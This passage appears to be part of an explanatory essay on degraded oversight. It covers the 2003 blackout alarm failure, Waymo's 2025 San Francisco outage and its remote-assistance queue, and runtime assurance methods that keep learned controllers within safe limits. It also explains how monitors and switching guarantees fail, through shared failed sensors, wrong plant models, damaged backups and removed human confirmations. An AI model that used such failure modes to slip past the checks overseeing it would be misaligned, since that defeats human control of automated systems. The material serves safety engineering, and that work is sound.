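On 14 August 2003 a cascading blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost their alarms that afternoon without knowing it, according to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

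The last valid alarm came in at 2:14 p.m. FirstEnergy's analysis suggests that the alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and that new data piled up until the buffers overflowed. The control system had no alarm to tell operators that the alarm program had failed. Everything else looked normal at first, because the system still collected correct measurements and the operators could control equipment from their desks.

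The company's computer staff knew more than its operators did, because automatic pages alerted the staff when the main server failed at 2:41 p.m. and when its backup failed 13 minutes later. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, and it made that server fail too. With both servers out, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew straight lines at the last valid value, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

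At 3:08 p.m. the computer staff restarted the main server. Its start-up checks showed that every expected process was running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether any were coming through.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down, with no alarm in FirstEnergy's control room. A neighbouring utility, AEP, had called at 2:32 p.m. about an earlier brief trip on one of these lines, which the two companies shared. It called again at 3:19 p.m. to say that its own equipment confirmed the trip. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its own correct records as a "fluke". An operator first told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating at 3:42 p.m., about 24 minutes before the wider cascade began.

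FirstEnergy's operators took silence as evidence that the grid was healthy. How much silence is worth depends on how often alarms normally sound. Suppose a control room usually gets six alarms an hour, and the chance that its alarm system has died is one in 1,000. If the system works, a completely silent hour has a probability of e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent. After such an hour, the chance that the alarm system is dead has risen to

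0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0025) ≈ 29 per cent

In a plant with one alarm every ten hours, the same silent hour raises the chance only to about 0.11 per cent. Operators therefore learn less from a silent alarm panel when the plant runs well and alarms are rare.

### Test alarms and cross-checks

A test alarm solves this by supplying regular traffic. At fixed intervals, a program creates a fake fault at the sensor end, and a separate timer checks that the alarm reaches the operator's screen. Such a test every five minutes would have exposed FirstEnergy's stall within minutes, as well as the failed repair at 3:08 p.m., which a check of running processes missed. With a learned controller, engineers have to label the fake readings so that the controller doesn't act on them or learn from them.

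North American grid rules now cover part of this. WECC's *TOP-010-1*, the British Columbia version of the standard, requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC, which writes the continent's grid standards, gives heartbeats and watchdogs (timers like those described above) as examples in its *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020). It also says the monitor must keep working when the alarm processor stalls. A monitor could do that and still check only that the alarm program is running, so an end-to-end test is safer.

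A cross-check compares two channels that should agree and treats a disagreement as a fault in at least one of them. AEP's phone calls were a good cross-check, but they failed because both companies trusted the silent system over the calls. A better rule is to treat any disagreement as degraded oversight until somebody explains it.

With only two channels, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A third channel allows a majority vote, but the majority can be wrong when two channels fail from the same cause. On the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao, for example, two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air had frozen in nearly the same position.

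A backup channel can also fail for an unrelated reason. MISO, the regional body that monitored FirstEnergy's grid, normally ran a program every five minutes to estimate the state of the network. That day an analyst switched off the automatic trigger to fix an error, got a good result at about 1 p.m., forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. His colleagues found out at about 2:40 p.m., and the program was not fully working again until 4:04 p.m. An alarm on the age of the last result would have revealed the mistake within minutes.

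Because FirstEnergy's alarms were silent before the blackout of August 14, 2003, its operators thought the grid was healthy and had no reason to cut off customers while doing so could still help. The task force's modelling indicates that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 p.m. would have kept the next major line in service. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and fairly places responsibility on the decisions of people and organisations, such as letting trees grow too close to power lines.

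### Measuring the queue for human answers

Human channels need a different detector because a heartbeat from an assistant's workstation shows that someone has logged in, but not that the team can keep up. To check whether the team is keeping up, the operator has to measure how many requests are waiting and how old the oldest one is.

For example, an invented fleet has 800 cars and remote assistants who can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request every 100 minutes, so eight arrive each minute and the assistants are busy 20 per cent of the time.

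A power cut then darkens the traffic lights, and each moving car now sends a request every 10 minutes. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the staff can answer. But a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so with W cars waiting, requests arrive at (800 − W)/10 a minute. This rate matches the 40 a minute that the staff can answer when W is 400, so the queue levels off at about 400 stopped cars, each waiting about 10 minutes.

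It gets there quickly. If nobody is waiting at the start, the number of waiting cars after t minutes is

W = 400 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

which gives about 157 cars after five minutes and 253 after ten. The number of new requests per minute meanwhile *falls*, from 80 at the start to about 42 after half an hour. A manager who watched only that number would think the surge was passing when nearly half the fleet had stopped.

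The jump at the beginning is still a good alarm. With a threshold of 25 requests in any one clock minute, the surge would reach the threshold in about 20 seconds. If normal requests arrive independently, false alarms would occur less than once a year. Real requests cluster around events such as parades, so false alarms would be more common. An operator could tolerate quite a few if the first response were only to call in more staff.

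If the cars' software then changes so that each car sends a request only once every 25 minutes, at most 32 requests arrive per minute, and the staff can clear the backlog of 400 cars in about 27 minutes. Halving the number of moving cars without changing the software would only just reduce demand to what the staff can handle, leaving no capacity to clear the backlog.

### The San Francisco outage of 20 December 2025

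Something like this happened to Waymo when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. CBT News' *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions* reports that the outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked roughly two hours later. Waymo's best account is its 30 January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services.

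Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases the car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the area affected by the outage. Some signals were dark from noon, but the company says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. it began to call some of its cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

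At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That is nearly two stops per car on average, but a summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrongly described them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and says that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage is less reassuring because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one, and Waymo has not published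 how long the stops lasted.

The city gave its account two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. The filing identified 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

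Three incidents affected the fire department directly. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car so more units could get in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, another car blocked a fire department unit, although dispatchers had sent companies electronic messages to avoid the area.

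The city also had trouble reaching the company. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One staff member spent 53 minutes on the line. Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up texting Waymo's chief executive, starting at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story.

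Waymo knew of two instances in which first responders had moved its cars manually, while the city documented at least four incidents. Neither explains the difference. The city may have included cars that responders moved in other ways, such as by hand signals, and it thinks its figure is too low because staff had more urgent work than paperwork. The accounts agree better on the number of cars that somebody had to fetch. SFCTA gives at least 63, and the remaining 4 per cent in Waymo's filing comes to about 64, including cars that had parked out of traffic.

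The larger disagreement between Waymo and the city is about what the outage meant. Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking and called the circumstances "a novel challenge". The scale in December was new, but the city pointed to an earlier overload of the same hotline. On a day in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to it, totalling 38 minutes, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

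### When Waymo should have stopped

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

That would have been at about 5 p.m. by Waymo's account, 55 minutes before it acted. In the invented fleet, the queue reaches nine-tenths of its final length in 23 minutes, so a decision after 55 minutes is too late to prevent much of it. Suspension also works slowly, because a car on its way to the depot still has to cross dark junctions. This may be one reason the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, although people also report things late. Waymo's chief executive told the mayor at 8:24 p.m. that the locations he had listed were clear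 and that her teams had cleared them before 7 p.m.

In the company's defence, stopping early would have taken away rides that passengers needed while public transport was also failing that afternoon. An operator that shut down at every dark signal would often do so unnecessarily, since Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday.

Koopman is probably right, but a suspension at 5 p.m. might have been too late for the ambulance, which met the stopped car less than half an hour later. Waymo had better warnings by about 3 p.m., when its depots were losing power and emergency dispatchers were calling the hotline. The company could have stopped taking new bookings then and let passengers finish their trips, a limited step that would have been easy to reverse. Instead, it told the Chronicle at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation.

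Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, it apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. The alert should catch a repeat of December, but it would not have revealed the problem in July 2026, when idling Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

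A broader alarm would count every car that has stood still for two minutes, whatever the reason. Waymo already collects most of this data, because California requires it to report such stops.

An operator can also act on a forecast. In November 2026, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported another suspension, after several cars had caused jams on flooded streets. Five days later, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company would pause before the next storms arrived. Pausing in advance avoids any delay in detection, but some days of service are lost when the storm turns out to be mild.

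### Confirmation requests as bottleneck or safeguard

Waymo's other main fix was to let staff mark a region as blacked out. The cars then have an explanation for the dark signals and can cross with fewer requests for confirmation. In its first account of the outage, Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale.

In the invented fleet, this cuts requests from one per 10 minutes to one per 25, which clears the queue. But confirmation requests also let humans oversee the controller, so removing them is an improvement only if the humans' answers rarely mattered.

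Suppose cars ask for confirmation at 1,000 dark junctions, crossing would be a mistake at five of them, and assistants catch four of those five. The fix removes 60 per cent of the requests. Removing them at random would also remove two or three of the four catches, while removing only requests where the car was right would remove none. The outcome depends on whether the car's confidence matches the real risk, and a learned system's confidence is least reliable in conditions it has rarely encountered.

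A car that sees no light may be unable to tell whether the signal is off or its view is blocked, and the blackout mark largely settles that question. The mark doesn't help when a police officer is directing traffic in the middle of the junction, as officers were in San Francisco that day, because the four-way-stop rule is then wrong. It is sensible to drop the confirmations that the mark makes redundant and keep those about people and vehicles in the junction.

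Human confirmation is not a perfect safeguard either. Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from an assistant. The senator notes in his findings that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. An assistant with hundreds of cars waiting may also approve requests more hastily. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. By that standard, Waymo would have to compare the combined errors of car and assistant before and after the change.

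Other remedies keep the check, such as adding staff. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The invented fleet would need enough staff to give about 100 answers a minute to handle the blackout comfortably, but they would be busy only 8 per cent of the time on a normal day. Using staff who have other jobs and can switch over at short notice would cost less.

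Another is to answer requests in a better order. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering the car at the back doesn't help until the one in front has moved. If a quarter of all answers are wasted this way, the staff in the invented example give only 30 useful answers a minute. The number of stopped cars then rises from 400 to 500, and the average wait from 10 minutes to almost 17.

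According to Smith, a system that pauses in a live lane while it waits for an answer, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve the label Level 4, which implies that it can reach a safe state without human help. The car could instead pull out of traffic if no answer comes within, say, 20 seconds. Where it can find somewhere to pull over, an overloaded help desk would then delay passengers more often than it would leave a car blocking an ambulance.

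Outsiders cannot judge how much safety Waymo gave up by cutting the requests. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, but that ratio means little without the number of requests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies disclosed how often their assistants step in. The most useful figure would be the share of confirmation requests in which the assistant told the car not to go.

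## Keeping the controller within safe limits without a human

In the invented fleet of 800 cars, a car could wait ten minutes for a remote assistant during a blackout. The car must stay safe during that wait, even if the learned controller makes mistakes. The usual solution is runtime assurance, which overrides the controller before it can put the machine in a dangerous state.

### The Simplex architecture

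Most runtime assurance follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) notes that it was originally a way to test new controllers on critical systems and to update control software without stopping the system.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. The learned controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. The backup controller does the job less well but is simple enough to verify. The decision module chooses which of them controls the machine. In a typical version, the same steps repeat many times a second in a robot, or once a minute in a slow plant:

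1. The sensors report the state of the machine.
2. The learned controller proposes an action.
3. The decision module predicts where that action would take the machine by the next check.
4. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the action goes ahead.
5. If not, the decision module discards the action and the backup takes over.

The same arrangement handles late actions. Nesti and colleagues point out that the software and chips that run neural networks are built for good average speed, so individual actions can arrive very late. If no action has arrived by the deadline, the decision module can switch to the backup.

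This design is attractive because engineers have to verify only the backup and the decision module, which are small. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller can be as complicated as its designers like but acts only while certain conditions hold. The backup doesn't have to complete the task. The Neural Simplex Architecture addresses when to hand control back to the learned controller, a separate problem that belongs with the return to normal operation.

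### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

The *safe set* contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For a car approaching a parked lorry, this set includes every combination of speed and distance in which the two haven't touched. It seems natural to let the learned controller drive until the car is about to leave the set.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. At 40 m from the lorry, the car is still in the safe set, but it will hit the lorry at about 9 m/s even if the backup brakes immediately.

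Predicting a few seconds ahead helps but doesn't solve the problem in general. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample with three states. The backup controller can keep the machine safely in the first state forever. The learned controller tries to move it to a second state that is also safe, but from which both controllers lead to failure. A decision module that checks only whether the next state is safe allows the move, and the machine fails one step later. A longer prediction would catch this, but adding enough harmless-looking states between the move and the failure would put the failure beyond any fixed prediction length.

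The decision module therefore has to use the *recoverable set*. A set of states R is recoverable if

- no state in R is unsafe, and
- from every state in R, one step under the backup leads to another state in R.

For the car, these are the states in which the gap to the lorry is at least the braking distance, v²/(2a). Braking reduces the gap and the braking distance by the same amount, so a braking car never leaves the set.

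Miller and colleagues prove that switching at the edge of such a set, R, is safe. When the machine is in R, the decision module lets the learned controller act only if its action would keep the machine in R. Otherwise the backup acts, which keeps the machine in R by the definition of R. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it, and R contains no unsafe states. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it holds even if that controller is faulty.

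The rule can be too cautious. In another of their examples, the learned controller would move the machine to a state from which the backup would fail, but would then bring it straight back. It could repeat this indefinitely without harm. The decision module never allows the move, because it checks only whether the backup could recover the machine.

### The cooling plant

Suppose a server room must stay at or below 32 °C. Under the heaviest load and the worst commands from the learned controller, it warms by 0.5 °C a minute. The backup starts every chiller and needs six minutes to stop the warming. The decision module checks the temperature once a minute, using a probe that may be off by 0.3 °C in either direction.

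Switching at 32 °C would let the room reach 35 °C. The correct threshold follows from subtracting everything that can go wrong:

- 3.0 °C for the six minutes before the backup halts the rise
- 0.5 °C for the minute between two checks
- 0.3 °C for the error of the probe

That leaves 32 − 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 28.2 °C. To check this, suppose the probe reads just under 28.2 °C when the room is at 28.5 °C. The learned controller keeps control for another minute and the room reaches 29 °C. The backup then takes over, and the temperature peaks at 32 °C six minutes later.

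The recoverable set here has to include time as well as temperature, because a room at 31 °C is safe if the backup has already run for four minutes but not if it has just started. If the backup still needs m minutes, the recoverable states are those with T + 0.5m ≤ 32. At the moment of switching, m is 6, so the true temperature can be at most 29 °C. A minute later, it can be at most 29.5 °C.

In general, with a limit L, a worst rise of r per minute, a backup that needs b minutes, checks every c minutes and a sensor error of e, the switch must come at

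L − r(b + c) − e

Most forms of degraded oversight change one of these numbers.

| Situation | Switch to the backup at |
| --- | --- |
| Good probe, checks every minute | 28.2 °C |
| Good probe lost, spare probe with an error of 1.5 °C | 27.0 °C |
| Good probe, readings up to two minutes old | 27.2 °C |
| Good probe, checks every five minutes | 26.2 °C |
| Spare probe and checks every five minutes | 25.0 °C |

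An operator might run the room at 27.5 °C to save energy. With the good probe, the learned controller can hold that temperature for months without interruption. With the spare probe, the backup takes over at once, even though nothing is wrong with the cooling. The operator's mode table therefore needs a lower target temperature for when the good probe is unavailable, or the learned controller will hardly ever be in charge.

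Engineers can raise the threshold again if they know the plant better. The calculation assumes that the room keeps warming at the full 0.5 °C a minute until the backup stops it. If engineers can show that the warming rate falls steadily to zero over the six minutes, the room warms by only 1.5 °C, and they can raise the threshold to 29.7 °C.

Every figure in the calculation except the limit was measured. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that a threshold estimated by testing remains an empirical finding, even when it is used in a formal proof. The subtraction guarantees that the room stays below 32 °C, provided that it never warms faster than 0.5 °C a minute.

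### Finding the recoverable set of a more complicated machine

A drone's state includes its position, speed, tilt and rotation in three dimensions, so a single subtraction can't determine which states are recoverable. One method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and always falls while the backup is in control. If every state below a certain level of this quantity is safe, a drone that starts below that level stays below it, so those states form a recoverable set. These sets are often ellipsoids, which leave out many states from which the backup could recover.

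Reachability analysis computes every state the machine could reach over the next few seconds, enclosing these states in a simple shape at each time step. The shape is always a little too large, and the excess grows with each step, so long predictions include many states the machine can't reach. The calculation can also take longer than the time the controller has between two actions.

If the estimated safe region is too large, the decision module may wait dangerously long before switching to the backup. A smaller estimate is safer, but it can make the backup take over needlessly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to get a larger region without slow calculations while the system runs. They do the heavy analysis in advance, separately for different operating conditions, and the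 decision module combines the stored results that apply to the current conditions. On their robot this took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The worst case, which a designer has to plan for, was 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times the average but still less than a tenth of the time between two control actions.

### Correcting the action instead of switching

Switching is drastic when the learned controller is only slightly wrong. A *safety filter* keeps it in charge and changes its action just enough to stay safe. The usual tool is a *control barrier function* h, which measures how much room is left. It is positive inside the set the machine must stay in, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only actions for which

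dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large, the machine may approach the edge quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted speed of approach shrinks with it, and at the edge it is zero. If the condition always holds, h after t minutes is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

The filter picks the action closest to the learned controller's proposal, u*, from those that meet the condition. That is, it minimises (u − u*)² over the permitted actions u.

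Suppose for a moment that the chillers in the server room act immediately. The room warms by 0.5 °C a minute without cooling, and each percentage point of cooling power reduces this by 0.01 °C a minute. Let h be 32 − T and α be 0.1 per minute. The condition becomes

0.5 − 0.01u ≤ 0.1 × (32 − T)

so the cooling power u must be at least 50 − 10 × (32 − T) per cent. At 27 °C the filter allows any action. At 30 °C it requires 30 per cent, so it raises a proposal of 20 to 30 and leaves a proposal of 40 alone. At 32 °C it requires 50 per cent, which exactly stops the rise.

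This filter would fail with the real chillers in the example, which need six minutes. It would call for more cooling at 32 °C, but the room would keep warming. The barrier function has to measure the distance to the edge of the recoverable set, so it must use the peak temperature the room would reach if the backup started now. Designing a filter therefore requires the same knowledge of the plant as designing a switch.

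α must also be small enough for the time between checks. With α at 2 per minute and one check a minute, the filter would accept a rise of 0.4 °C a minute at 31.8 °C, and by the next check the room would be at 32.2 °C, above the 32 °C limit.

Jäger and colleagues list further problems. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited actuators is an open research problem. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and for some machines there is no guarantee that it will finish in time. If constraints conflict, there may be no permitted action. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out valves and motors.

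Some designers instead blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as the machine approaches its safe limits. This makes the commands smoother, but the average of two good actions can be bad. If the learned controller steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, weighting them equally sends the machine into the tree.

Filters and switches work well together. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the filter could correct single bad actions while the switch handles cases where the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold. For the server room, a switch alone is probably enough, because temperatures change slowly and ten minutes of extra cooling costs little. A car needs a filter more, because braking hard at every small error would be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous.

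### Can a program learn when to switch?

Several groups have tried to find better switching rules with reinforcement learning. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box-shaped piece of airspace. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so it could be used only once per flight. Without the backup, randomly varying wind blew the drone out of the box in about a quarter of the flights.

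The simple rule used for comparison opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge of the box. The learned rule also used the drone's speed and the wind. Training penalised it for leaving the box and, by an adjustable amount, for opening the parachute. Lazarus and colleagues limited the learned rule to a weighted sum of a few measurements because a neural network in the decision module would itself be hard to verify.

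At first, the learner opened the parachute on every flight. Learning by trial and error requires random actions, and a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps. If the learner opens the parachute at random on one step in 200, fewer than 1 per cent of 1,000-step flights finish without it, so the learner has few examples of a normal flight ending well. Starting from flights under the fixed-distance rule solved this problem.

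The learned rule then consistently beat the fixed-distance rule, with fewer exits from the box for the same number of parachute openings. But the fixed-distance rule is a weak baseline, because it treats a drone flying along the edge the same as one flying towards it. A hand-written rule based on the time left before the drone crosses the edge might have removed much of the learned rule's advantage. The experiment also covered only one simple route.

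Miller and colleagues used a neural network to decide when to leave the untrusted controller in charge of a vehicle that had to stay close behind a leader without hitting it. The network earned a point for every step in which it left the controller in charge, and any safety violation brought a penalty too large for those points to offset. With their settings for the longer runs, the maximum score is 200 and the penalty is about 1,485. Later events count for less, but even a collision on the last of the 400 steps lowers the score by about 200.

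They compared this with a decision module that used reachability analysis, in 100 simulated runs per scenario with random starting conditions. The figures show how much of the time the untrusted controller was in charge.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachability analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car behind another at constant speed | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle behind a leader driving in circles | 56.6% | 7.4% |
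| The same with an obstacle in the way | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft behind a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft in formation behind a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method violated safety in these runs. The learned switch was also much faster. It took about 6 milliseconds per decision for the formation of four aircraft, while reachability analysis took 876 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 12 m/s to travel more than 10 m.

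These are good results, but they don't show that the learned switch is safe. The mathematical guarantee applies to the best possible switching rule under the modified score, and nobody can confirm that training found that rule. In two of the five scenarios it didn't, since reachability analysis left the untrusted controller in charge for longer without a violation. Miller and colleagues chose among networks that had been safe in tests, but a hundred runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would be far too high for a machine that needs its decision module every day.

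A smaller set of runs with fixed starting positions is harder to interpret. Reachability analysis led to one violation, and a simpler simulation-based method led to two. Miller and colleagues consider this unsurprising because both methods can switch too late if they use the edge of the safe set. But the team reports using the recoverable set only in the car-following scenario, where all three violations occurred. The follower may have started outside that set.

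Keeping the untrusted controller in charge also doesn't guarantee that the job is done well. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the network for staying near the right position behind the leader, the untrusted controller's share of control in the car-following scenario fell from 65.3 to 5.6 per cent. The backup was apparently just as good at that task. An operator should therefore reward the result that matters, such as energy saved or trips completed.

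Two papers from Tsinghua University use no learning in the decision module. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) describes a rule that switches to the backup controller when the state gets too far from its target, and keeps the backup in charge for a fixed number of steps. In a small simulated example, the learned controller alone made the system unstable. With switching added, the system oscillated around the threshold when the backup's minimum stay was one step, but switched once and settled when it was 30 steps.

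In their other paper, *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems*, Lu and Mo (2022) consider a plant whose state cannot be measured directly. They compare the two controllers' proposed actions and switch when these differ too much. They tested this on a simplified simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, with ten noisy measurements of eight hidden quantities. A deliberately destabilising controller made the process diverge when used alone, but not with the switch. With a good controller, the switch rarely intervened, and raising the threshold reduced the performance loss very quickly.

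Disagreement between the controllers is a warning sign that an operator could easily add to almost any plant. But Lu and Mo's guarantee is weaker than the one from a recoverable set. They prove that the system's average performance penalty stays finite, which allows occasional large excursions. A server room could meet that guarantee and still sometimes exceed 32 °C. The proof also requires a plant that follows linear equations and a particular kind of random noise.

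For a decision module that must keep the controller within safe limits without human supervision, a fixed rule with a proof seems better than a learned one wherever engineers can derive one. A learned rule could still be useful within the limit set by the fixed rule, for example to switch early when a smooth handover is possible.

### Tests on physical machines

The Simplex architecture has also worked outside simulation. Nesti and colleagues used it on a pendulum that a motor keeps upright and on a small four-wheeled rover with a camera and lidar. For the pendulum, they calculated a recoverable set with a Lyapunov function. The rover's surroundings were too varied to describe with equations, so the researchers set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both cases, the backup prevented faults in the learned component from causing a failure.

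In this design, the neural network runs under Linux in one part of a chip. An isolated part runs the monitor and the backup under a simpler operating system with predictable timing, and also handles the connections to sensors and motors. The monitor keeps running if the network's side crashes or an attacker takes it over, but both parts depend on the same chip and power supply.

Jäger and colleagues tested their version on a wheeled robot that follows a path, first in two kinds of simulation and then on the real machine. A neural network trained to imitate another controller drove the robot, with a standard path-following program as the backup. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

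In 2022, Cofer and co-authors reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network with runtime assurance. Such tests show that the switching works on real hardware, with real delays and noise. They are less useful for predicting what happens in an emergency, because the researchers choose the faults and the rest of the machine is working properly.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof for the recoverable set assumes that the decision module has correct information about the machine's state and a correct model of the machine, and that the backup still works as it did when engineers verified it. Degraded oversight can make any of these assumptions false.

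**The monitor and the controller may share the sensor that failed.** If the server room has only one temperature probe and it gets stuck at 26 °C, the reading won't prompt the learned controller to cool the room or the decision module to switch controllers. The room could reach 40 °C without an alarm. Comparing the two controllers' proposals doesn't help, because both rely on the same stuck reading.

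A monitor can only check what its inputs contain. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the car's internal description of the scene. Every later check may be logically correct and still let the car hit her.

The best solution is to give the monitor its own sensor. An identical sensor can fail from the same cause, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in engineering, cites similar experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main worry is software faults that every identical copy shares.

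With two probes, the decision module should act on the higher reading. This causes some unnecessary switches to the backup when a probe drifts upwards, but a single probe stuck low can't keep the module from detecting a hot room. A missing or outdated reading should also trigger the switch. The backup then has to work without the reading, which it can do here because it simply runs every chiller at full power.

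**The model of the plant may be wrong.** Suppose the servers run hotter than expected and the room warms by 0.8 °C a minute. The decision module still switches at a reading of 28.2 °C. In the worst case, the room is really at 28.5 °C just before the reading reaches 28.2 °C, and it warms for seven more minutes to 34.1 °C.

A wider margin would cover this. Assuming a worst-case rise of 0.8 °C a minute lowers the threshold from 28.2 to 26.1 °C, and the operator pays for the extra cooling every day. The operator also has to guess in advance how wrong the model might be.

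The decision module can also test its assumption and switch when it detects the room warming faster than 0.5 °C a minute, but sensor error delays detection. If each reading may be off by 0.3 °C, the module can take five minutes to tell a rise of 0.8 °C a minute from one of 0.5, and the room warms by 4 °C in that time. The test is worth having, but it is reliable only if the room starts well below the threshold.

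**The emergency may have damaged the plant on which engineers verified the backup.** If a fire destroys one of the chillers, the backup might need ten minutes instead of six to halt the temperature rise, and the room then peaks at 34 °C. If the remaining chillers can't halt the rise, the recoverable set is empty and no threshold is low enough. This is the most serious of the three failures because the event that creates the need for the backup also weakens it, and adding a separate probe doesn't solve the problem.

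Several backups can help. Jäger and colleagues let the decision module switch from one backup to another, for instance to recover faster. They do this to widen the range of conditions from which the robot can recover, but the idea also suits damaged plants, provided that the backups don't depend on the same equipment.

In the server room, another backup could shut down servers, which reduces the heat produced instead of carrying it away. Suppose this halts the temperature rise within two minutes. Its threshold is then 32 − 0.5 × (2 + 1) − 0.3 = 30.2 °C. If the damaged chillers can't keep the temperature below 30.2 °C, the servers shut down and the room stays at or below 32 °C, even if nobody knows yet that a chiller has failed.

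This can shut the servers down unnecessarily when the chillers are healthy. In the worst case, the room warms to 32 °C before the chillers halt the rise, passing the temperature at which the servers shut down. To rule that out, the chillers would have to take over at 26.1 °C instead of 28.2 °C. An operator might reasonably accept a rare unnecessary shutdown, because the worst case requires the heaviest load, the largest sensor error and the slowest response all at once.

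Shutting down servers may itself do harm if a hospital or an emergency call centre depends on them, and a program that only compares temperatures can't account for that harm. Someone with the authority to decide may prefer to let the room reach 34 °C for an hour, but the automatic limits will prevent it unless there is a proper way to change them.

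## Authorising and writing a temporary emergency rule

Letting the server room reach 34 °C for an hour means changing a limit that engineers set for good reasons. Someone needs the authority to make that change, and it has to end after the hour. A written temporary rule can settle both points.

### What the rule has to contain

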